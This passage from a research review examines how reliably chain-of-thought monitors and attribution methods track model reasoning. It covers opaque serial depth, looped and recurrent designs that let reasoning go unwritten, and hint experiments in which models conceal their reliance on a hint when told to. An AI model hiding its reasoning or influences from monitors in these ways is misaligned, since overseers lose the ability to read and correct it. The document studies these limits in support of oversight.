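Summing paths creates a problem for long reasoning, because errors compound from link to link. Suppose each link sends 90% of the credit back to the right place. The share still in the right place would be 73% after three links, 59% after five and 35% after ten. Even at 99% per link, it would fall to 37% after 100 links.

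CAGE's shares of credit always add up to 1, so after five links the missing 41% has gone to the wrong sentences. A total of 1 therefore doesn't show that the method has kept track of the reasoning.

The 90% figure is illustrative, but researchers could measure the real one in the box puzzle, where the cause of every written step is known. They could check the credits for each step separately, multiply together the shares assigned correctly, and compare the product with the result for the whole chain. If the result for the whole chain were much lower than the product, errors at one step would probably be making errors at the next more likely.

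Credit for early facts shrinks even when every link is correct. In the three-step example, the entries for boxes 1 and 7 each got half as much credit as the entry for box 12, although the answer depended on all three. If the same pattern continued for eight steps, the entry for box 1 would get 1/128 of the credit, or 0.8%. An unused box would then need only a little stray credit to outrank it. An average score across the needed facts could hide this, so it's worth also reporting the rank of the lowest-ranked needed fact.

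Real attributions can show a similar slope. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2026) uses a small diffusion model with about 355 million parameters. The model starts with a masked response and fills it in gradually, here over 64 steps, rather than writing from left to right. The researchers trained it on questions about made-up categories, such as whether Bob is a "shumpus" or something else. The right answer followed from a chain of two to five facts in the prompt, which also contained facts outside the chain.

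A version of integrated gradients, applied to the model's internal layers, calculated how much each fact favoured one answer over the other. When the model was right, the facts in the correct chain received 15 percentage points more of the positive credit than their share of the text would predict. Random sets of facts of the same size received slightly less than predicted on average, and 95% of them were below 7.5 points. At every chain length, credit generally rose from the first fact to the last.

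Difficulty varied within this dataset, but the 15-point figure pools all chain lengths, so it can't show whether attribution got worse at finding the path as chains grew longer. Only 12 of the 500 test questions had five facts, so even a separate figure for that length would be very uncertain.

When the model chose the wrong option, the correct chain still received 13.8 points more credit than expected, and the difference from the right answers was well within chance. Aswal and Hudelot conclude that the model had found the relevant facts but used them wrongly. However, the facts the model cited in its own reasoning also tended to receive more credit. Those facts differed from the correct chain in only 42 cases, and Aswal and Hudelot couldn't tell which received more credit in them. They also left out 145 of the 500 questions because the model had named the wrong subject or an option that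 wasn't offered, and those may be the cases in which it lost track of the correct chain. They didn't test the effect of removing the credited facts, and they describe their results as hypotheses for such tests.

Yuan and colleagues ran deletion tests separately on right and wrong answers. With image and text ranked together, the areas under the deletion curve were 0.171 for right answers and 0.176 for wrong ones, so their method was about equally faithful on both. This matters for oversight because an attribution method that worked only on correct reasoning would be of little use for finding out what went wrong.

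### Attribution graphs

Token attribution can show that an answer depended on the word "Dallas", but not what the model did with it. An attribution graph tries to fill in the middle. Building one usually takes five steps:

1. Train a simplified replacement for part of the model. Each layer contains a block called an MLP, which transforms the activations of one token at a time. A transcoder is a network that learns to produce the same output as this block using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature has a meaning that people can recognise.
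2. Run the replacement model on a prompt and record which features are active.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the possible next tokens.
4. Remove weak features and links until the graph is small enough to study.
5. Work out what the remaining features represent, and test this by suppressing or strengthening them.

For the third step, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, give the formula

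A(s → t) = aₛ · w(s → t)

where aₛ is how active feature s is and w(s → t) is the strength of its effect on t in the replacement model. If a feature for Texas has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 on a feature that promotes the word "Austin", it contributes 2.

A well-known graph shows how models name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". Researchers at Anthropic first worked this out by hand for a Claude model. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated most of this work for Llama 3.1 8B. It uses the model's own neurons as features and simplifies only the calculation of credit, so the model's output is unchanged. It then groups neurons with similar causes and effects, and language models describe each group.

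Arora and colleagues scored the descriptions by having another model use them to predict which words would activate a group and which outputs the group would promote. The predictions' average correlation with the true values was 0.77 for words and 0.81 for outputs, compared with 0.78 and 0.65 when people wrote the descriptions. Scores varied a lot between groups, and the automatic description of the causes of the group that promotes "Austin" scored only 0.44. They also found that the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activity well only in the first three layers, so someone who labels a feature from nearby words will often miss its cause.

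This example has two steps, but a graph of longer reasoning contains many more links, and each stage can introduce errors. The transcoders don't copy the original blocks perfectly, pruning removes weak links that may matter together, and a wrong label can mislead the reader of an otherwise accurate graph.

### Using graphs to check reasoning

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, trained a classifier to predict from a graph's shape whether a reasoning step was correct, so they didn't have to read the graphs. They had Llama 3.1 8B solve problems in writing and built a graph at the end of each step. The classifier's inputs included the number of active features, how strongly they were active, and the shortest path from the prompt to the output. Each transcoder had 131,072 features, with at most 128 active for any token.

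| Task | Steps that were wrong | AUROC from graphs | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| True/false logic | 0.2% | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| School maths word problems | 6.6% | 0.70 | 0.63 |

The other methods included linear probes, which scored between 0.53 and 0.56 on activations averaged over the step. Even in arithmetic, the graphs are far from usable for detecting errors. To catch 95% of the wrong steps, the classifier had to flag 37% of the right ones. Since only 1.2% of steps were wrong, about 97% of its flags would be false alarms.

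Zhao and colleagues varied difficulty by using arithmetic problems with five, seven or ten operations. The model's accuracy on whole problems fell from 87% with five operations to 53% with ten. The AUROC of most methods stayed roughly stable, and the graphs still scored highest. The researchers left out problems with three operations because the model made too few mistakes on them.

This is the closest any of these experiments comes to a degradation curve for attribution, and the curve is fairly flat. But the classifier judged one written step at a time. A ten-operation problem has more steps than a five-operation one, yet each step is still usually a single calculation such as 14 + 7 = 21. The researchers also discarded everything after a model's first mistake, because it was unclear whether a correct calculation based on a wrong number should count as correct. The result suggests that this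 kind of check can still work on longer problems when the model writes out small steps. It provides little evidence about how well the check works when a single step hides a lot of reasoning.

Changing the task lowered scores much more than adding operations did. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 0.57 on the word problems, and one trained on the word problems scored 0.46 on true/false logic, slightly worse than guessing. Training on all three tasks together mostly solved this for arithmetic and word problems, but the score on true/false logic still dropped from 0.76 to 0.65.

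The graphs also suggested what caused a few of the errors. On the problem 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9 but then multiplied 14 by 7 before adding the other 7. The graph for that step contained an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set this feature to zero and ran the step again, the model added 7 first and got the right answer, 147. They corrected another mistake by strengthening a feature that was too weak. These two successes were selected, so they show that such repairs are possible but not how often they would work.

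### Cost and changing goals

Zhao and colleagues say their method takes too much computation to be a practical checker. Advanced reasoning models most need checking, but their searching and backtracking could obscure what happens in a single step, so the researchers chose a model that writes fairly direct solutions.

Shen and colleagues try to reduce the computation needed for longer reasoning by tracing only a few tokens in each sentence. They discard tokens that the model was very sure about, replace each of the others with an alternative, and keep the ones whose replacement most changes the rest of the sentence and the model's next predictions. They then compare a graph of the model's internal computation with one based on the written sentences, and treat a large difference as a sign that the text doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. The method did better than existing detectors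 on four datasets. However, leaving a token out of the graph can break a path, and longer chains have more places where this can happen. Tracing a sample of short chains both fully and partially would show how much partial tracing misses.

Some interpretability researchers have changed their goals. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind explained in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* why his team now judges its work by results on tasks that stand in for safety problems in current models. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text, which is much easier for an overseer to use than a graph with thousands of links. A deletion test can't score such text directly, so researchers would have to turn its statements into predictions about what the model will do and check whether those predictions still come true when the reasoning gets longer.

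## Measuring how much reasoning a model can leave unwritten

A CoT monitor reads only text, so its value depends on how much of its reasoning a model has to write down. If a model can follow eight boxes without writing anything, the monitor may get only the final colour. Researchers estimate how much reasoning a model can leave unwritten either by calculating from its design how long a chain of hidden computation could be, or by making it answer immediately and seeing how hard a task it can still solve.

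### Why long reasoning has to pass through the text

Korbak and colleagues base their argument on how information moves through a standard transformer. It can move up from one layer to the next and across from an earlier token to a later one, but not down. It can return to the first layer only as a written token, which the model takes in as new input.

Suppose a model has 60 layers, and a calculation needs 600 layers' worth of steps, each depending on the one before. The calculation can't fit into one pass, so it has to return to the first layer at least nine times, each time through a written token.

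This shows that some of the information the model uses must be in the text, but people may not be able to understand it, because a model could in principle give words private meanings. Korbak and colleagues think current models mostly use words as people do, because they learned from human writing. The text also doesn't have to contain everything the model uses, since later tokens can draw directly on the activations of earlier ones. The model only has to write down results that must go back to a lower layer.

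More importantly for oversight, the reasoning a monitor is looking for may be short. An agent might need thousands of tokens of reasoning to write a large program, but none to leave out one security check. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that even on hard tasks, the harmless reasoning could appear in the text while the incriminating part stays hidden. The argument therefore supports relying on a monitor only when the harmful part itself needs long reasoning. Experiments on CoT necessity try to create this case.

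### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind quantified this argument in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (March 2026). They measure the longest chain of computation a model can carry out between one interpretable step and the next. Counting layers would be simpler, but people disagree about what a layer is, and some kinds of layer do more computation in sequence than others.

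They break the network down into small operations that either combine two numbers, such as by adding or multiplying them, or transform a single number. Operations that don't depend on one another can happen at the same time, so adding n numbers in pairs takes log₂ n steps, rounded up. The depth is the number of operations on the longest path from input to output.

Their example is a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, and applies a ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero.

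| Layer | Multiply | Add | ReLU | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The first hidden layer needs no addition, because there is only one input. Each later layer adds four numbers, which takes two steps. The total depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues did the same count by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models, treating every input and output token as interpretable. With the longest text each model accepts, the depth is at most 4,490 for the model with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. For the larger model, the formula is

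11,322 + 20 log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens. Even at full length, the text accounts for only 340 of the 11,662 steps, and doubling it adds 20. The researchers also released a program that does the count in seconds instead of hours. Its figures are about 28% higher, because it misses some shortcuts, such as folding one extra addition into a sum that the network is already computing.

The way depth grows depends on the type of model. If L is the number of layers and D the number of activations per token, the depth is

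- O(L(log T + log D)) for a standard transformer
- O((L + T) log D) for a recurrent network

where O(…) means that the depth grows no faster than the expression in brackets, apart from a constant factor. Each layer of a transformer adds up lists of D numbers and, when it gathers information from earlier tokens, lists of T numbers. Pairwise addition keeps both terms small. A recurrent network instead carries a hidden state from each token to the next, so a chain can run the whole length of the text. With 60 layers and 100,000 tokens, the longest path through a transformer goes through 60 layers, while the longest path through a recurrent network has about 100,060 stages.

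Depth also rises quickly if a model feeds its final activations back into its first layer instead of writing a token. Each reasoning step then adds a full pass to the same unbroken chain of computation, so 1,000 steps give 1,000 times the depth of one pass.

### Which steps count as interpretable

All these figures depend on which steps the researcher marks as interpretable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking whether people can use a step to answer questions about the model's reasoning, or whether training pushed the step towards human-like text. They accept that both checks involve judgement.

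Redwood Research's version, called NLS depth, uses a stricter rule that a developer can apply before training a model. A step counts as interpretable if it meets three conditions:

- The model first learned to produce outputs there by imitating material that people understand, such as text, code or images.
- The model can still produce only tokens whose meaning came from that training, apart from a few with defined uses, such as an end marker.
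- Nobody has changed the model so that it treats the tokens as a different kind of data, such as a code for its own activations.

Training also must not send error signals backwards through the step, since this could make the tokens useful to later layers but meaningless to people.

For a standard transformer, Redwood Research gives the approximation

NLS depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where d is the number of activations per token, S is the number of tokens, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. With 60 layers, 8,192 activations and 131,072 tokens, the depth is 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Doubling the number of layers doubles this figure, while doubling the text adds only 60. NLS depth isn't directly comparable with the Gemma 3 figures, because Redwood Research lets a single operation be any function of two 32-bit numbers.

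By this measure, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and depth has grown slowly in recent years. Running the same layers twice before each token would add as much depth as years of ordinary growth.

A weakness of the rule is that it still counts a model's tokens as interpretable even if further training makes the written reasoning unreadable. Redwood Research accepts this so that developers can calculate the depth before they train anything, and recommends testing monitorability separately.

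*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) studies a text diffusion model, which drafts a whole block of text and revises it over many rounds. This model passes both tokens and lists of numbers from each round to the next, and its measured depth depends heavily on whether the lists are treated as interpretable. The depth is up to 23,571 if they are, or 1.1 times that of the matching Gemma 4 model, and up to 608,016 if they are not, or 28.6 times. The higher figure assumes 48 rounds, although the model usually stops after 12 to 16.

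To choose between the two figures, Engels and colleagues limited each list to a mixture of the model's eight most likely tokens, and saw no drop in performance on maths, science and coding tests. Keeping only tokens with a probability of at least 3% didn't lower performance either, and most of those tokens were the same as or similar to words at or near that position in the final text. This is good evidence for the lower figure when the limit is in place. Under Redwood Research's rule, DiffusionGemma still counts as very deep, because the lists go beyond the ordinary set of tokens.

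### Why a bound on depth doesn't measure ability

A model may use much less depth than its design allows. If training set all the output weights in the tiny network to zero, the network would output zero for every input. A circuit with no operations could do the same, but the depth count would still be 9. Finding the true depth would mean searching every circuit that computes the same function, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate the depth of one circuit and treat it as an upper bound.

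Bounds on two models can therefore rank them wrongly. From one example, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, probably have less depth than ordinary ones. But when Engels and colleagues ran the same program on Gemma 4, the bound was 21,235 for the mixture-of-experts model with 26 billion parameters and 13,750 for the ordinary model with 31 billion. Similarly, Redwood Research considers DeepSeek-V4-Pro's high NLS depth a flaw in Redwood's own definition, because the extra depth comes from long chains of calculations that do very little work.

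These small operations also don't convert to steps of reasoning at any fixed rate, so a bound of 11,662 can't be used to determine whether a model can follow three boxes or 30 in its activations.

This matters for OpenAI's claims about GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...* (Kahn, 2026) describes a report in The Information that Astra runs some of its layers repeatedly before producing a token, with no text in between. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X that the depth of the computation graph for the company's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

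That still leaves room for a large increase. Redwood Research thinks OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were. *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability* (MBaert, 2026) also points out that Pachocki didn't specify whether the figure covers one token or a whole response.

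The difference could be very large in some looped designs. A transformer caches results from each token so that later tokens can use them. Suppose a model runs its layers ten times per token but has only five cache slots for those runs, so the sixth run overwrites the first run's result. The first run on the next token can then use the sixth run's result from the previous token, without that result passing through the text. The chain of unwritten reasoning can therefore grow by about five runs with each token. After 1,000 tokens, it could be about 5,000 runs long, even though no token had more than ten. Nobody outside OpenAI has shown that Astra works this way.

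MBaert also tested how many steps of arithmetic models could do without writing them out. The prompts listed simple instructions, such as "b = b - d", and the model had to give one variable's final value immediately. Astra succeeded half the time at about four times as many steps as GPT-5.6 Sol, the next-best OpenAI model, and seven times as many as GPT-4. MBaert then found that Astra could sometimes predict the result without doing every step, so new versions of the test used operations that make such shortcuts much harder, including swapping variables. Astra's lead on these versions was still about threefold.

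If Pachocki's figure is right, a model's depth alone is a poor predictor of how many steps it can do in its activations. Astra may have learned during training to use its layers more efficiently, or to do more of the work in parallel.

The order of the steps in the prompt can also affect how many a model can do without writing them out. MBaert's prompts listed the calculations in the order the model needed them. A question such as "What is the capital of the country where the Taj Mahal stands?" reverses that order, because it mentions the capital first but the model has to identify the country before it can find the capital. Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without chain of thought*, used questions that chain facts together, and the models managed far fewer steps, though Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. A graded task set should keep the order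 the same at every level.

### No-CoT time horizons

A no-chain-of-thought (no-CoT) time horizon directly measures how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down. *Think Fast* (Gould, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) tested 14 models on 43 benchmarks with more than 30,000 questions. The tasks include arithmetic, chess puzzles, science exams and detecting sabotage in code. Most require a single-token answer, so the model has to do all its reasoning before it writes anything.

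The study placed questions on two scales of difficulty: how long a person would take, and how many reasoning tokens a reference model uses. It corrected accuracy for guessing, so that 62.5% on questions with four options counts as 50%, and then fitted a logistic curve, which can be written as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ˢ)

where t is the question's difficulty, h is the horizon, and s is how quickly success falls as questions get harder. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time.

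GPT-5.5's horizon was about 3 minutes of human time, or 1,500 reference tokens. This estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from under a minute to about an hour. The horizon of the best models had doubled every 373 days, with an interval of 167 to 691 days, which means it could be growing by a factor of about 1.4 to 4.5 a year.

An earlier measurement gave similar results. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, used only maths problems and found a horizon of 3.5 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a doubling time of nine months.

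These horizons are lower bounds on what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. A different prompt might improve its results, so a researcher who tries only one could badly underestimate the model. ryan_greenblatt found that repeating the problem in the prompt substantially improved results. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, a follow-up to *Think Fast*, adding the numbers 1 to 500 to the prompt as filler raised Astra's accuracy on competition maths from 77% to about 89%. On one set of strategy questions, however, adding just the numbers 1 to 10 lowered its accuracy by 14 points.

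The filler result also shows a limit of opaque serial depth as a measure. The extra tokens hardly lengthen the longest chain, but they give the model more places to do calculations in parallel. Two models with the same depth can therefore differ greatly in how much reasoning they leave unwritten.

An agent that writes thousands of tokens can do some unwritten reasoning at each one, so a horizon of 3 minutes doesn't limit it to 3 minutes of unwritten reasoning over a whole task.

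The human times are a weaker part of the evidence because many are estimates. If every estimate were twice the real time, the horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be correct. An error that grows with difficulty would distort both. If the estimates rose in proportion to the real time to the power of 1.2, a real doubling of the horizon would look like a 2.3-fold increase, and a measured doubling time of 373 days would correspond to a real one of about 448. The token scale doesn't require estimates of how long people take, but it depends on how much the reference model tends to write.

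Even accurate human times wouldn't make tasks of the same length equally hard for a model. In the follow-up, Astra's horizon on the benchmarks with a usable fitted curve ranged from 15 seconds on KenKen, a number puzzle, to 2.6 hours on judging an AI agent's behaviour from a record of its actions. People probably spend much of those hours reading, while a model can process the whole record in one pass.

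For a degradation study, it's better to measure the limit on the study's own tasks. With the box puzzle, a researcher can make the model name the final box and colour immediately, and find the number of steps at which it succeeds half the time. If a CoT monitor misses something on puzzles with fewer steps, the model may never have needed to write it down.

### When the tasks become too easy

Astra has made the pooled horizon much harder to calculate. In the follow-up, which used 37 of the benchmarks, Astra scored at least 98% on ten. It matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33, and its average score across all 37 was 19.5 points higher. On the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, Astra scored 55% and GPT-5.5 scored 1%.

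The fitted horizon on the single-token tasks was 2.5 hours, but the interval ran from 13 minutes to far beyond the length of the longest tasks. The curve was so shallow (s = 0.28) that it predicted 35% success on tasks ten times as long as the horizon.

To constrain the curve, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail every question. This reduced the estimated horizon to 19 minutes, with an interval of 8 minutes to 1 hour. With only three imaginary benchmarks, at 4, 8 and 16 hours, the estimate was 43 minutes and the upper end of the interval was 5.1 hours. Leaving out the benchmarks on which accuracy hardly varied gave 9.2 minutes, which is probably too low because it discards Astra's best results.

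The researchers guess that Astra's horizon is 15 to 40 minutes. One reader objected that Astra might well solve some tasks of 2 hours or more, and that the data supported only a horizon of more than about 8 minutes. The reader's conclusion is safer, since the upper limit comes mainly from questions that Astra was never given.

The difficulty at which Astra succeeded 80% of the time changed much less, from 1 minute without the imaginary benchmarks to 1.5 minutes with them, because real data covered that part of the curve. Studies of strong models should report both thresholds and add longer tasks before the existing ones become too easy.

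In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought (CoT) monitoring is "progressively diminishing", partly because models are much smarter even when they write no reasoning. He also attributed the decline to models' growing ability to manipulate their own reasoning and to the blending of reasoning with messages and tool use. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, but because several causes act at once, the comparison can't show how much unwritten reasoning contributed.

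### Adding hidden steps to the same model

Looped models allow a more controlled experiment. They run the same layers several times before each token, so a researcher can add hidden computation without changing the model's weights or the task. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, October 2026) does this with two small models from ByteDance's Ouro family. The larger, with 2.6 billion parameters, has 48 layers and normally runs them four times, the equivalent of 192 layers. The researchers also tried six loops and eight, which is double the usual hidden depth.

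The study used eight tasks. In five, the prompt contained the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. In the other three, it contained a condition that should affect the answer. A monitor, Qwen3.8-27B, checked whether the written reasoning showed that the model had relied on this information. In stress tests, the prompt either told the model to hide this reliance or warned it that a monitor was looking for signs of such reliance.

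Wang and colleagues compared TPR_mc, calculated on correct answers, for the same questions at all three loop depths. On three tasks, the score fell as the number of loops rose. The table shows results for the smaller model, which has 1.4 billion parameters, when the prompt told it to hide its reliance on the guess.

| Task | Score, 4 loops | Score, 8 loops | Tokens written, 4 loops | Tokens written, 8 loops |
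|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% | 10,276 | 10,592 |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% | 7,082 | 7,432 |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% | 7,693 | 8,033 |

In one logic puzzle, the model mentioned the user's guess 22 times in its written reasoning when run with four loops. With six loops, it mentioned the guess six times and used it as a check on its own work. With eight loops, it gave the same answer without mentioning the guess.

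On the other five tasks, the score stayed fairly stable. Task difficulty didn't explain the pattern. The health and safety tasks had very different success rates, but the score didn't fall consistently on either, and the three tasks where it did also varied in difficulty. Across 32 combinations of task, model and stress test, changes in the score had no significant correlation with changes in accuracy (−0.13) or in reasoning length (0.25). With so few combinations, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.35 to be significant, so these tests could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

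Length separates the two groups of tasks, although it doesn't explain the change within each one. With four loops, the smaller model wrote more than 7,000 tokens on each of the three tasks where monitorability fell, and fewer than 1,800 on each of the others. Extra loops may matter more on tasks that involve a lot of reasoning, because the model has more steps it could leave unwritten. A ceiling effect may also hide some changes, since the other models in the study scored between 84% and 100% on four of the five stable tasks under the same instruction.

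A change in the model's accuracy without the hint can also lower TPR_mc. But unaided accuracy would have to fall very far, such as from 60% to about 25%, to cause a drop as large as the one on the logic task, and it stayed roughly the same on most tasks. Noise is a bigger concern, because the researchers ran each question only four times and kept any question on which the added information appeared to help.

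The extra loops may also have made the models better at following the instruction to hide something. The result for a monitor is the same, but the experiment would then have measured skill at concealment as well as hidden reasoning.

Wang and colleagues also compared a different looped model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, with six ordinary models of similar size or depth. When not instructed to hide anything, Nanbeige4.2-3B scored 81% on average, compared with 67% to 77% for the others. Differences in training could easily outweigh the effect of its two loops, so the comparison doesn't contradict the Ouro results, but it shows that knowing a model has loops isn't enough to predict its monitorability.

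## Measuring chain-of-thought monitors

The limits on unwritten reasoning suggest that CoT monitors fail mainly on easy tasks, which is reassuring because the most dangerous tasks are likely to be hard. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that on an easy task, the written reasoning may only rationalise an answer the model has already reached in its activations. On a hard task, they argued, the written reasoning is part of the computation, so the model has to put important steps where a monitor can read them.

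The main support for the rule comes from experiments that make a hint harder to use. Experiments that keep the hint simple but make the question harder tend to give the opposite result.

### Making a hint harder to use

Hint experiments test whether a model's reasoning mentions a clue that affected its answer. A simple hint gives the answer outright, for example in a tag that looks like part of the question's metadata. The model can copy the answer and write an ordinary-looking argument for it.

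A complex hint gives the answer in encoded form. One example numbers the letters from A = 0 and gives the correct option as letter (X + D) mod 4, the remainder when X + D is divided by 4. With X = 23 and D = 3, the sum is 26, the remainder is 2 and the answer is C. If a model has to write out this calculation to follow the hint, it will leave evidence that it did so.

As Dhoot and Hao (2026) recount in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Emmons and colleagues found that Google's Gemini models often followed simple hints without acknowledging them. When given a complex hint, the models chose the hinted answer hardly more often than with no hint, and when they did follow the hint, they worked through its code openly. Dhoot and Hao repeated the experiment on 11 models from six families, using 60 science questions from GPQA.

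They kept only questions that a model answered correctly in at least two of four runs without help. Otherwise, a model that didn't know the answer might choose the hinted option by chance. With this filter, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the answer from a complex hint about half as often, so some of the apparent hint-following without the filter was probably guessing.

Dhoot and Hao measured how often each model gave the hinted answer without acknowledging the hint, then subtracted how often it gave that answer when given no hint. For simple hints, the difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. For complex hints, the largest difference was 5 points, for Qwen3-32B. A rate of 10% on 60 questions has a standard error of about 4 points, so the smallest differences could be noise, but GPT-5.5's 38-point difference is too large to be.

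Another possible explanation for the low rates on complex hints is that the model ignores a coded hint, either because it can't decode it or because being made to reason makes it less likely to take the shortcut. In both cases there is no hidden influence for a monitor to miss, so the result is weak evidence of how well monitors work. Dhoot and Hao acknowledge that they can't distinguish between these explanations with their experiment.

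It helps to separate how often a model follows hints from how often it hides the hints it follows. A model that follows 80% of hints and hides 10% of those has the same rate of hidden use, 8%, as one that follows 10% and hides 80% of those, but a monitor would do well on the first model and badly on the second. In the experiment, Gemini 3 Flash followed simple hints most often but hid them at about the average rate, while GPT-5.5 hid the largest share of the hints it followed but followed them only moderately often. A monitor's degradation curve should therefore plot how often the model hides the hint in runs where it followed it.

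### How much a model needs its reasoning

Dhoot and Hao also made five kinds of coded hint, each at three levels of difficulty.

| Kind of hint | Example at the easiest level | Example at the hardest level |
|---|---|---|
| Letter arithmetic | (X + D) mod 4 | (D × V + X) mod 4 |
| Large products | (381 × 350) mod 4 | (42098 × 4657) mod 4 |
| Repeated steps | Replace x with (83x + 15) mod 97, three times | Replace x with (15x + 87) mod 97, eight times |
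| Elimination | The option is not A, and its position is odd | Its position is at most 3, at least 2, and odd |
| Indirection | Work out (D + V) mod 4, then find the letter at that position in CBDA | The same, with (R × N + H) mod 4 |

For each model, kind and level, they calculated a necessity score:

necessity = accuracy at decoding the hint with written reasoning − accuracy when answering immediately

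Nearly every model decoded nearly every hint with written reasoning, so the score depends almost entirely on how well the model does without written reasoning. A model that could not decode hints without written reasoning would still guess the right option out of four a quarter of the time, so it would score about 0.75 rather than 1.

Models differed greatly in which tasks they needed written reasoning to solve. Almost all of them could solve the elimination puzzles without it, but gpt-oss-120b and OLMo3-32B could not. Most models needed it for the large products, though GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did not. A monitor's curve for one model may therefore not apply to another, even on the same tasks.

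Necessity also did not rise steadily with difficulty. Accuracy without reasoning was mostly flat across the three levels. The design of the hints may explain much of this, because the levels differ more in appearance than in the work they require. The remainder after dividing by 4 depends only on a number's last two digits, so longer numbers don't make the necessary calculation harder. For 42098 × 4657, a model needs only the remainders of 98 and 57, which are 2 and 1, to get the answer, 2. In the hardest elimination example, "at least 2" and "odd" already leave only the third option, so the remaining condition is unnecessary. The repeated steps are a better basis for a graded task set, because each result feeds into the next and no comparable shortcut exists.

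The results also depend on how missing answers are scored. Models sometimes ran out of tokens before answering or declined to answer immediately, and Dhoot and Hao's main results exclude these runs. Counting them as wrong made reasoning look more necessary, especially for gpt-oss-120b and OLMo3-32B. It also gave Gemini 3.5 Flash a negative score on the hardest repeated steps, because the model often used up its token budget while reasoning.

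Necessity does not fully explain monitorability. If it did, models would hide coded hints mainly where they can decode them silently. Among runs that followed a hint, however, concealment had little or no correlation with necessity and stayed below 30% for every combination of model and task. Models often wrote out calculations they could have done silently. This helps monitors, but Dhoot and Hao warn that the openness could disappear if developers trained models against monitors, because the models don't need to write those steps.

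### Harder questions

Anthropic reported in 2025, however, that models seemed to disclose hints less often, on average, when the question was harder and the hint stayed simple. Those models are now several generations old, but the pattern has since appeared elsewhere. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju tested two small models on logic puzzles in three sizes. Monitorability fell as the puzzles grew, and it was also lower on GPQA than on an easier set of science questions.

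Xiong and colleagues suggest that a model's text shows how it reached the answer when it can derive the answer itself, but that otherwise the model relies on the hint without clearly saying so. This is plausible, but the study's scores can't confirm it. The scores use g-mean², which includes a true positive rate. If that rate is calculated as in OpenAI's hint tests, it can change with the model's accuracy when no hint is given. The study also sets the minimum effect for a hint at only 5%, so some of the effects it counts may be noise.

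These results seem to conflict with evidence that written reasoning matters more on hard tasks. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu took correct solutions by Gemma-2-9B, changed one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. When the change was a misleading sentence, such as a confident claim that a wrong answer was right, the model followed it to a wrong answer in 6.5% of continuations on school maths, 22.3% on a broad set of exam questions and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks.

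The gradient also appeared among exam subjects with the same four-option format, from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts. Llama-3.1-8B had a similar gradient with higher rates. A small DeepSeek model trained to reason followed the altered steps much less often, in 16.8% of cases on the hard tasks, so such training can weaken the pattern considerably.

The figure for hard tasks is probably too high. Two people checked a random sample and found that the model had followed the altered step in 24% of the hard cases, compared with 44% under the study's own labels for the same sample. They found rates of 15% for exam questions and 0% for school maths, so the rate still rises with difficulty, but less steeply.

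Jia and Mu conclude that monitors have trouble with both easy and hard tasks. On easy tasks the written reasoning has little effect on the answer, and on hard tasks the model follows a wrong step to the end before anyone can intervene. The problem with hard tasks is serious for an agent that acts while it reasons, but much less so for one that finishes reasoning before it acts, because a monitor can then read the whole chain and block the action.

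More importantly, the experiment measures whether the text affects the answer, whereas a hint experiment measures whether the text reveals a particular influence. A chain of thought can affect the answer without revealing that influence.

### Levels of necessity

Bürger and colleagues tested this possibility directly in October 2026. They distinguish four levels of necessity, based on what a model needs its written reasoning for. The factor is whatever the monitor is meant to detect, such as a hint, a patient's age or a plan to cheat. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

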